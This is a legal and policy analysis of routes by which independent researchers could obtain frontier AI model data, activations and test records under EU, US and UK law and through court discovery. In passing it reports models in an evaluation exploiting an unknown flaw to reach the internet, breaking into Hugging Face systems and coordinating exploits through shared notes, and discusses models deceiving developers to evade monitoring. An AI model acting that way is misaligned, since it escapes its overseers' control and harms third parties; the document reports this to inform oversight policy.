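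AI models can also come under Article 40 as part of a designated platform. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the DSA can apply to a large AI model built into a service that is already designated. It quotes a Commission source who gave Grok, the chatbot inside X, as an example. Google's search engine is also designated, and it shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its results.

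In one of the first known vetted projects, Vermeulen and Lemoine report, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaigning group, is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. The project shows that researchers can use vetted access to study an AI feature. But a study of lost clicks needs records of what users did, a kind of data platforms have always collected, so the project does not show whether a coordinator would order Google to open the model that writes the summaries to researchers.

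### Can "data" include model internals?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the lack of a definition by treating data as a fixed set of aggregated, anonymised numbers that they chose in advance. An AI developer would have even more reason to prefer that meaning, because it would exclude nearly everything a safety researcher wants.

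Researchers have several arguments for reading "access to data" in Article 40 of the DSA broadly. Recital 96, on regulators' access to data, includes "training data and algorithms" where appropriate. Article 40 uses the same phrase for regulators and vetted researchers, and a court would normally give a phrase the same meaning throughout an article. Freshfields, a law firm that advises large companies, also thinks the article may cover the datasets used to train and assess algorithms.

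The delegated act gives examples of the data researchers can request, and the European Commission expected the list to grow. Most of the examples concern users, posts and advertisements, but the list also includes data on content moderation systems and data from testing new features before release. One example is the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. A developer's internal tests of a model before it goes into ChatGPT are fairly similar to these feature tests.

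Another argument for coverage relies on the EU's Data Governance Act, from which the delegated act takes its definition of a secure processing environment. That law defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which could include weights and activations. The argument's weakness is that the Commission did not also adopt that definition of data in the delegated act.

A company could reply that recital 96 mentions training data only when discussing regulators. Recital 97, which discusses vetted researchers, gives the example of the number of people who viewed a post before the platform removed it. Article 40(3) also suggests a narrower right for researchers, since it entitles only regulators to an explanation of how a company's algorithms work and how the company tested them. If legislators did not give researchers a right to have an algorithm explained, they probably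 did not mean to give them the algorithm itself.

That reply is persuasive for weights but less so for records. To provide an explanation, a company's engineers have to answer questions, perhaps repeatedly, and there are practical reasons to reserve that for regulators. Giving researchers an existing dataset is a different kind of burden. Access under the DSA is also meant to let vetted researchers judge whether a company's safety measures work. Article 35 includes "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems" among those measures, and it would be difficult for researchers to judge a test without seeing its results.

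The best reading is probably that records of model tests count as data, that training data can count when the research requires it, and that weights are a borderline case. Activations are harder to classify because the company has to produce them first, though once saved they are clearly data about how a system behaved.

### The university group's application

Suppose the group applies in January 2027 for material on the model behind ChatGPT. The group belongs to a university, takes no money from OpenAI and intends to publish, so it should meet the personal conditions fairly easily.

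The group's research question, whether activations separate true statements from false ones, is about language models in general, so the coordinator could fairly ask what it has to do with systemic risk in the EU. The group should narrow its 10,000 prompts to subjects listed in Article 34, such as voting rules and medical advice, and write them in several European languages. It could then describe the project as a study of whether ChatGPT misleads people about elections and health in ways that its answers do not reveal.

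OpenAI must assess its systemic risks and publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, including data related to those risks and to its efforts to reduce them. Both documents may help the group justify its request. If OpenAI identifies false answers as a risk and honesty training as a remedy, the group can say it wants to check that remedy. Researchers may also request data outside the catalogue, so OpenAI could not defeat the request just by leaving the honesty data out.

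This step would be much harder for a group studying whether a model would sabotage its developer's research or help someone build a weapon. "Public security" might cover the weapon risk, but the DSA addresses harm that arises through a service's design or use in the EU. Both risks fit more naturally under the EU AI Act.

The group must then show that it needs each item. OpenAI could challenge the request for activations by citing the finding by Goyal and colleagues that extra transcripts can nearly replace a hidden layer. The group would answer that transcripts and activations work best together. Asking for one or two layers instead of a hundred would help its case and make the request look more proportionate.

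If the coordinator agrees, OpenAI's obvious response to the request for activations is that they do not exist. The delegated act's recitals accept non-existence as a possible reason why a company cannot give access. Under *Bubon* and most freedom of information laws, that would be enough to refuse the request, but under Article 40 it is not quite enough. The coordinator has to consider whether the lack of access is permanent or temporary, and OpenAI could end it in an afternoon by running the prompts. The company must also propose an alternative that is good enough for the research. It might offer to run the prompts itself and let the group study the results on its servers, which is nearly what the group asked for.

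Still, the DSA does not expressly oblige a company to create data, and a cautious coordinator might not want to be the first to demand it. OpenAI could offer additional transcripts as an alternative, and the coordinator would then have to decide whether they are sufficient. That is a technical question about interpretability, which a media regulator is not well placed to answer. The delegated act lets the coordinator consult independent experts, and it surely should here.

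The honesty data exists, so OpenAI would have to rely on confidentiality instead. The coordinator would ask how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether secure conditions would prevent it. A secure environment removes much of the risk of copying, but it offers less protection against researchers remembering a training method they have studied. The coordinator might therefore allow access to a sample of the data, or to the example conversations without the automated graders.

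The group has a fair chance of obtaining some honesty data, as well as OpenAI's internal test results if it adds them to its request, and a smaller chance of obtaining activations. Either outcome would be more than it could expect under public records or human rights laws. If OpenAI used every step available to it, the process could last until late August 2027, and the company might have replaced the model by then. The group would be wise to name the exact version in its application and ask OpenAI to preserve it.

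The right to public data would add little. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it will apply to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but most conversations are private, and internals never appear there. Its main use might be to protect researchers who collect ChatGPT's answers automatically. Since the Commission objected to X's ban on scraping, they could argue that OpenAI may not suspend their accounts for doing so. OpenAI would reply that an answer written for one user is not public.

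### British and American counterparts

Britain could create a similar right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety, but researchers get no access under the Act until ministers do so. Boutopoulou, lead author on a report for a publicly funded taskforce on access to platform data, was still arguing for better access in September 2026.

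The British power applies to services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, mainly those that let users share content or search the web. ChatGPT's search function is probably covered. Ministers have some freedom to decide what information researchers can obtain, and they could explicitly name test records or training data, which would avoid the European argument about what "data" means. But research on a model's honesty would still have to qualify as research on online safety.

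The American proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Senators from both parties released a draft in December 2021 and introduced the bill in December 2022 and again in June 2023. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, would review researchers' proposals. Large platforms would have to supply the data for approved projects, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against those that refused. Congress let the bill lapse both times. It would probably not have covered ChatGPT, because its sponsors wrote it for services where people mainly view other users' posts.

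## Do laws on frontier AI open models to outsiders?

Laws on frontier AI usually apply to a model because of its capabilities or the computing power used to train it, whereas the Digital Services Act selects services by their number of users. Frontier AI laws also deal directly with the risks that most concern safety researchers, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. But they mostly require companies to report information to governments or publish it, and Britain has no such law.

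| Measure | What the state can obtain | What an independent researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents; access to the model and its source code | Read a summary of the training data; join a test if the Commission appoints them |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Reports on the company's risk assessments | Apply to the company for access to released models |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of internal risk assessments | Read what the company publishes; report an incident |
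| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports | Read what the company publishes |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that companies volunteer, for up to 30 days | Nothing |
| British practice | Models that companies volunteer | Nothing |

### The Commission's power to test a model

The EU AI Act places duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

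Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the company's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Those words do not mention activations but seem broad enough to cover them. Under most freedom of information laws, the university group's request would fail because the activations do not exist yet. A company could hardly raise that objection under Article 92, because an evaluation consists of running the model and recording what happens.

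The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An outside researcher could therefore see a closed model's internals whether or not the company agreed. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, a condition that many academics could meet more easily than a commercial evaluator like Apollo Research. But the Commission chooses the experts and the question. The experts must keep the company's secrets, and the Act does not require the Commission to publish what they find. If the Commission appointed a member of the university group to investigate a model's hacking ability, she could not also use her access to run the honesty experiment.

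Outsiders might be able to prompt an evaluation indirectly. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company for the panel's own work.

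Researchers outside the panel can send it evidence, but they have no right to a reply. The group would also struggle to give the panel the grounds it needs to suspect a risk, because the group wants the activations to find out whether there is one. A team that had already used ordinary prompts to show that a model gave dangerous medical advice would have a stronger case.

The Act gives one group of outsiders, companies that build their own products on a general-purpose model, a formal right to complain about that model to the AI Office. A researcher could try to persuade such a company to complain, but the Commission would decide whether to act and would receive any evidence.

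Talks held before the Commission formally demands access may matter a great deal. Article 92 allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with a company about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access, but researchers have no role in it. A company that expects a demand has a reason to offer something first. OpenAI has already agreed to give the Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported.

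In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems. The proposal included no right of access for researchers.

### The public summary of training data

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Anyone can read the summary without applying for access. The AI Office's template, published in July 2025, includes the main kinds of data, the names of large public datasets, and the websites that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10% of domains. The summary covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

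The summary would help the university group only a little. A company could disclose that it had used conversations written by contractors and by other models without showing any examples or identifying the ones meant to teach honesty. The Act's recitals mention copyright holders among those who should benefit, and a list of websites is much more useful to them than to someone studying a model's behaviour. The summary might still help show that a relevant dataset exists, which would matter if the group applied for the data under another law. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

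### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how a company can meet the Act's duties. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must show the Commission in another way that it complies with the Act.

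The Code provides for external evaluators before and after a model's release. Before release, a signatory should have independent outsiders test the model for systemic risks. The signatory may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

After releasing a model, the developer should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain-of-thought of both. It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure.

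Of these measures, the post-release commitment comes closest to what the university group needs, because the group could apply on its own initiative and publish the results. It also includes a version of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. However, the company picks the evaluators, and rejected applicants cannot appeal. The group could tell the AI Office that a signatory was breaking its commitment, but could not make the Office act. It would also have to present its study as research on a systemic risk. For post-release evaluators, the Code lists access to model versions and their written reasoning, but does not mention activations or training data.

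For tests before release, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. A company may meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. In their January 2026 paper on dangerous capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues match each phrase to a level of access:

| Level | Phrase in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Time |
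|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box, with checkpoints, chain-of-thought, versions without safety training, and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt; topics included in or excluded from training; description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | State of the art | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Also deployment settings and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
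| AL3 | More innovative | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets | Also a breakdown of the training data, safety datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The paper treats AL1 as the minimum for a signatory and argues that frontier companies could already offer AL2. It derives the minimum partly from the Code's rules for monitoring after release. If a company must show outsiders an unguarded version of the model after release, showing it to evaluators before release should add little risk or cost. This inference is sensible, but the Code does not state it, and the paper acknowledges that others could read "appropriate" differently.

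Companies have not always met even the least demanding part of this scheme. The Code suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, before the Commission could enforce the scheme.

Both parts of the university group's request fall mainly under AL3. The paper generally classifies access to some activations as grey-box, but its AL2 list omits activations, while its AL3 list includes them in full. Safety training datasets also appear only at AL3. A signatory could therefore refuse the whole request and still claim to have followed the state of the art.

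The Code's wording ties the standard partly to what companies already do. In January 2026 the paper found no company that had disclosed training data beyond AL1, and no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. If one developer began routinely letting evaluators study activations, the AI Office could treat that as the state of the art for everyone. This gives researchers a way to raise the standard without new legislation, but also gives each company a reason not to be the first to allow such access.

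### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design and explain their own safety practices while public bodies check the claims. The main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

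So a company must disclose whether outsiders examined the model, but it does not have to let them examine it. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 is also weak on the checking. It gives no state agency a power to test models, and what the state learns about failures depends largely on the definition of a "critical safety incident". A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, if:

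- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

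A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

A serious event can fall outside this definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* explains that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and were looking for solutions to the test. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, adds that the agents left one another notes in an internal software repository to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

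Public accounts mention no injuries. The break-in might qualify under the clause on deception, but only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company in that position that it had nothing to report.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, but people without access to a company's systems are unlikely to know about most of them. SB 53 exempts the companies' reports from California's public records law, so researchers cannot read them. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised yearly summary. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

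The university group would get almost nothing from this. It studies whether a model knowingly states falsehoods, which matters under SB 53 mainly when the deception helps the model escape control. The group could, however, look for published company claims that the group's own tests contradict. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a well-documented contradiction might interest the Attorney General, whose investigators have stronger powers than any researcher.

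Singer and colleagues name New York and Illinois as states that have followed California. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them and publish yearly reports. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It would have covered a theft of weights that hurt nobody, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, gives researchers no way to request access.

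### The unpublished federal framework

At the federal level, developers submit models voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, told officials to create a classified method for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks for up to 30 days with the model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it.

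The White House presented the resulting framework to leading companies in August but did not publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It leaves out open-weight models. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints, so a reviewer would have little chance to trace a problem that arose midway through training. The models would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them.

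An independent researcher can neither start such a review nor read its results. In principle a university could become a trusted partner, but the government has published no criteria for choosing partners. Even partners receive only early use of the model, not access to its internals.

Groups and analysts with different political views have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The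 government has since refused to release it to Protect Democracy.

Publishing the rules the coalition asked to see would let outsiders judge the tests and the criteria for partners, and it might show smaller developers whether they could take part. It would not give researchers a role in the process or open any models to outsiders.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 (H.R. 9925), would create a federal framework under civilian control. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Its audit provisions could bring outside specialists into companies. But an auditor answers the questions that the law or the client sets, so the university group would benefit mainly if the audit reports were public and detailed. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on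 3 January 2027.

### Britain's reluctance to legislate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has early access to many frontier models but no legal right to it. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that this was not enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

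The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, made a broader proposal on 5 December, calling on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she also compared worldwide spending on AI, at more than £2 trillion a year, with the £80 million for AISI. An institute of that size cannot study everything, which is a practical reason to involve universities and non-profits as well.

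The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test. He told the BBC that a country that imposed one might lose access to frontier models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

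Officials reportedly also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The fear had some basis, since the White House had blocked British testing for a time before reversing the decision in October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

The evidence for Reynolds's warning is mixed. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece against regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure is consistent with the warning. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so other causes must account for a good part of the delay. The difference of four percentage points is also small, given that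 the EU has adopted the AI Act.

The argument is also weaker for access after release. If Parliament required tests before a model could go on sale, a company could launch elsewhere first, but it would have to withdraw a product from paying customers to avoid a law that gave researchers a right to study models already on sale. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, maintains that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. The university group's experiment could wait until after release, but a test of whether a model might help to build a weapon would have to come before it.

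The government's position has not been entirely consistent. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of its approach. On 19 October ministers tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith describes a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as helping the government to understand AI security incidents and prevent more of them. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would have to settle the details. On either account, the government would hold the power, and researchers would gain nothing directly.

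For now, British ministers prefer an international agreement. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with provisions on transparency and independent verification. A commitment to verification could eventually support researchers' access, but only if the compact specifies who may verify.

### Through the state or directly?

Governments have practical reasons to keep access to themselves. Deep access can expose dangerous material. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them. An evaluator who works with several companies may also carry technical knowledge from one to another. Public laboratories already have secure buildings and staff with security clearance. A government can also test whether a model helps with weapons by using secret knowledge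 that it would not give to a university.

A company would find it easier to deal with one public tester than with hundreds of applicants, because each new evaluator takes up the time of engineers and security staff. If every university group could demand its own set of activations, companies would need a small department to answer the requests, and somebody would have to decide which ones came first.

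The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the state should control access but wants outside specialists to check the results. It proposes that research centres with long-term federal funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards for frontier models. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would address the NSA's double role, but the assessors would depend on the government, and their work would probably remain classified.

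That dependence matters because the American testing centre, CAISI, has become less independent. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. The centre's director lost the job in April, within days of his hiring. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million and has stopped publishing its research.

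Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a centre with more influence might get better access from companies but tell the public less about what it found. Outside researchers would then have to trust the government's account as well as the companies'.

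Britain shows a less visible form of the same problem. AISI still publishes, and nobody has accused ministers of changing its results. But if the government avoids legislation for fear of losing early access, the companies and the White House have some influence over British policy because they can withdraw that access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI become an independent technical body that supports third-party assessments. It argues against making AISI a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted adviser. Separating the two jobs might protect cooperation with companies, but AISI would still need another authority that could demand access when cooperation failed.

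Another argument for a direct right of access is that officials choose which questions to study. The American order focuses on hacking, and officials everywhere have reason to put weapons and cyberattacks first. They may think it less urgent to study whether a model's activations distinguish truth from falsehood, even if the answer would help others detect deception in more dangerous settings. A researcher with that right could study a question that no agency had thought of, or one whose answer might embarrass the government.

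The security argument is strongest for weights and for versions without safeguards, and much weaker for the university group's request, which includes neither. A law could reserve the most dangerous access for public testers and let researchers apply for the rest. The Digital Services Act already works roughly like this, with a regulator vetting applicants who choose their own questions.

The EU could give the AI Office a similar job by amending the AI Act, since the Office can already demand access to models and appoint outside experts. The same design would be riskier in the United States if Congress gave the job to CAISI, because a centre whose staff report to the White House would decide who could investigate American companies. Rejected researchers would need a right to challenge that decision in court.

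## What have courts made AI companies show their opponents?

Private litigants have already obtained some of what researchers want. In 2024 a group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had leverage over OpenAI because they were suing it. Their lawyers agreed terms with the company for viewing its training data. Futurism noted that OpenAI had never let an outside party do so before.

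In American civil cases, each side must generally give the other the evidence it asks for, a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the evidence to be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A judge considers, among other things, what is at stake, which side holds the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. If the evidence is confidential, the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees it and how they use it.

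A party can obtain evidence without first proving its case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors asked for the datasets Meta had used to fine-tune its Llama models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said they only had to show that the request was worthwhile under the Rule 26 factors. But the court also thought the datasets would probably be irrelevant unless they contained the authors' works. A request for the university group's honesty data would have the same problem in a copyright case, because example conversations written by contractors are unlikely to copy a novel.

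### A secure room in San Francisco

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main issue is whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which US copyright law permits. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, handles most of the disputes about evidence.

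The Times asked for training data in February 2024. Wang approved the terms of inspection that October, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). OpenAI would make the data available at its San Francisco offices or another secure location, on these conditions:

- Reviewers work in a secure room, on a laptop that connects only to the computer holding the data.
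- They leave phones, cameras and drives outside. They may take notes on a separate computer and record statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy any training data into the notes.
- OpenAI may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies anything.
- Reviewers may request print-outs of "reasonable and limited portions" for court papers, and OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object.
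- The plaintiffs name each reviewer at least five business days before that person's first visit. Reviewers must qualify to see material marked for attorneys' eyes only, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Reviewers could also ask to have their own software installed, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. A California judge adopted a similar arrangement for the authors, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). These conditions would suit the university group fairly well, because it wants to know which kinds of falsehood the company trained against and could answer that with counts and categories, without taking any text away.

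In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the Times and other publishers said the inspection had gone badly (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software and had shut down searches in progress. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI said at the time that the loss resulted from a configuration change the publishers had requested. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

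OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. The publishers now say it had already searched the data for their articles, in an internal project called Giraffe that studied how models repeat training text. They say they established this only by questioning an OpenAI witness under oath a second time, in April 2026. An independent researcher has no comparable way to check a company's claim that a request is too burdensome.

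Other plaintiffs have obtained more than a supervised viewing. In January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give the lawyers in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Piracy Monitor's *Judge admonishes nVidia of dragging its feet in infringement lawsuit* describes an April 2026 order for NVIDIA to produce information about the pirated book collections allegedly used to train its NeMo models. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which applied to Microsoft, also covered data from the later phases of training, a category that includes honesty data.

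### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, to see how often it repeated their articles to users. In May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publishers' demand inappropriate and said the company would fight for its users' privacy. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to save new logs that autumn.

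The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted 20 million as a starting point. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected, stressing that the conversations were private, but Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (quoted in ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

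Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang considered sufficient. The publishers would receive 20 million logs out of tens of billions, OpenAI would first remove identifying details, and the protective order would govern how the publishers used the logs. She also reasoned that conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

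OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Magistrate Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reported that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The publishers say OpenAI already held the larger set in de-identified form while it was arguing about privacy.

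Their July motion asks the court, among other things, to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations because the company deleted or replaced about a tenth of those originally selected. The court has apparently not yet ruled on the motion.

Lawmakers could combine sampling, de-identification and restricted use in the same way for a researcher access scheme. But the court process was slow. The publishers began asking for logs in May 2024 and waited about 20 months for a version they could use, even though they had several law firms and a judge willing to issue repeated orders.

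### Have courts ordered access to weights or activations?

No court is known to have ordered a developer to let an opponent inspect the weights or activations of a closed frontier model. The Times sought to inspect OpenAI's models, but the publicly known dispute was about ordinary queries. Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024) summarises a report that OpenAI had capped the number of queries through its API and wanted to charge retail prices for more.

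Copyright plaintiffs may not need access to model internals. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court found that the model's parameters contained song lyrics, which it inferred from ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts.

American procedure would probably allow a deeper inspection in the right case. Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side controls. Running a model on chosen prompts and recording its activations is a fairly natural example of testing. The fact that the activations do not exist yet should therefore matter less than it does under freedom of information laws. The party would still have to persuade a judge that the test was relevant and proportionate.

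Product liability seems a more likely setting than copyright for a dispute over model internals. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In a case like theirs, the company's training methods and its own test results bear directly on whether the product was defective. If the company blamed an unforeseeable error, the plaintiffs could argue that activations would show whether the model had detected the danger.

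The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make such evidence easier to get. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure, and if the company fails to comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. According to the directive's recitals, disclosure can include new documents that the company makes by compiling or classifying existing evidence. That comes close to covering activations, but running a model on new prompts goes beyond compiling. Only people who have suffered certain kinds of damage can claim, so researchers cannot use the directive simply to study a model.

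### What happens to the evidence

Protective orders normally let the parties use confidential evidence only for the lawsuit. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group had sued a newspaper for defamation, and the paper obtained information about the group's donors through discovery. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a judge could forbid the paper to publish this information, because the paper had it only through the court's procedures. A public watchdog that obtains a company's secrets through discovery can therefore be barred from telling the public about them.

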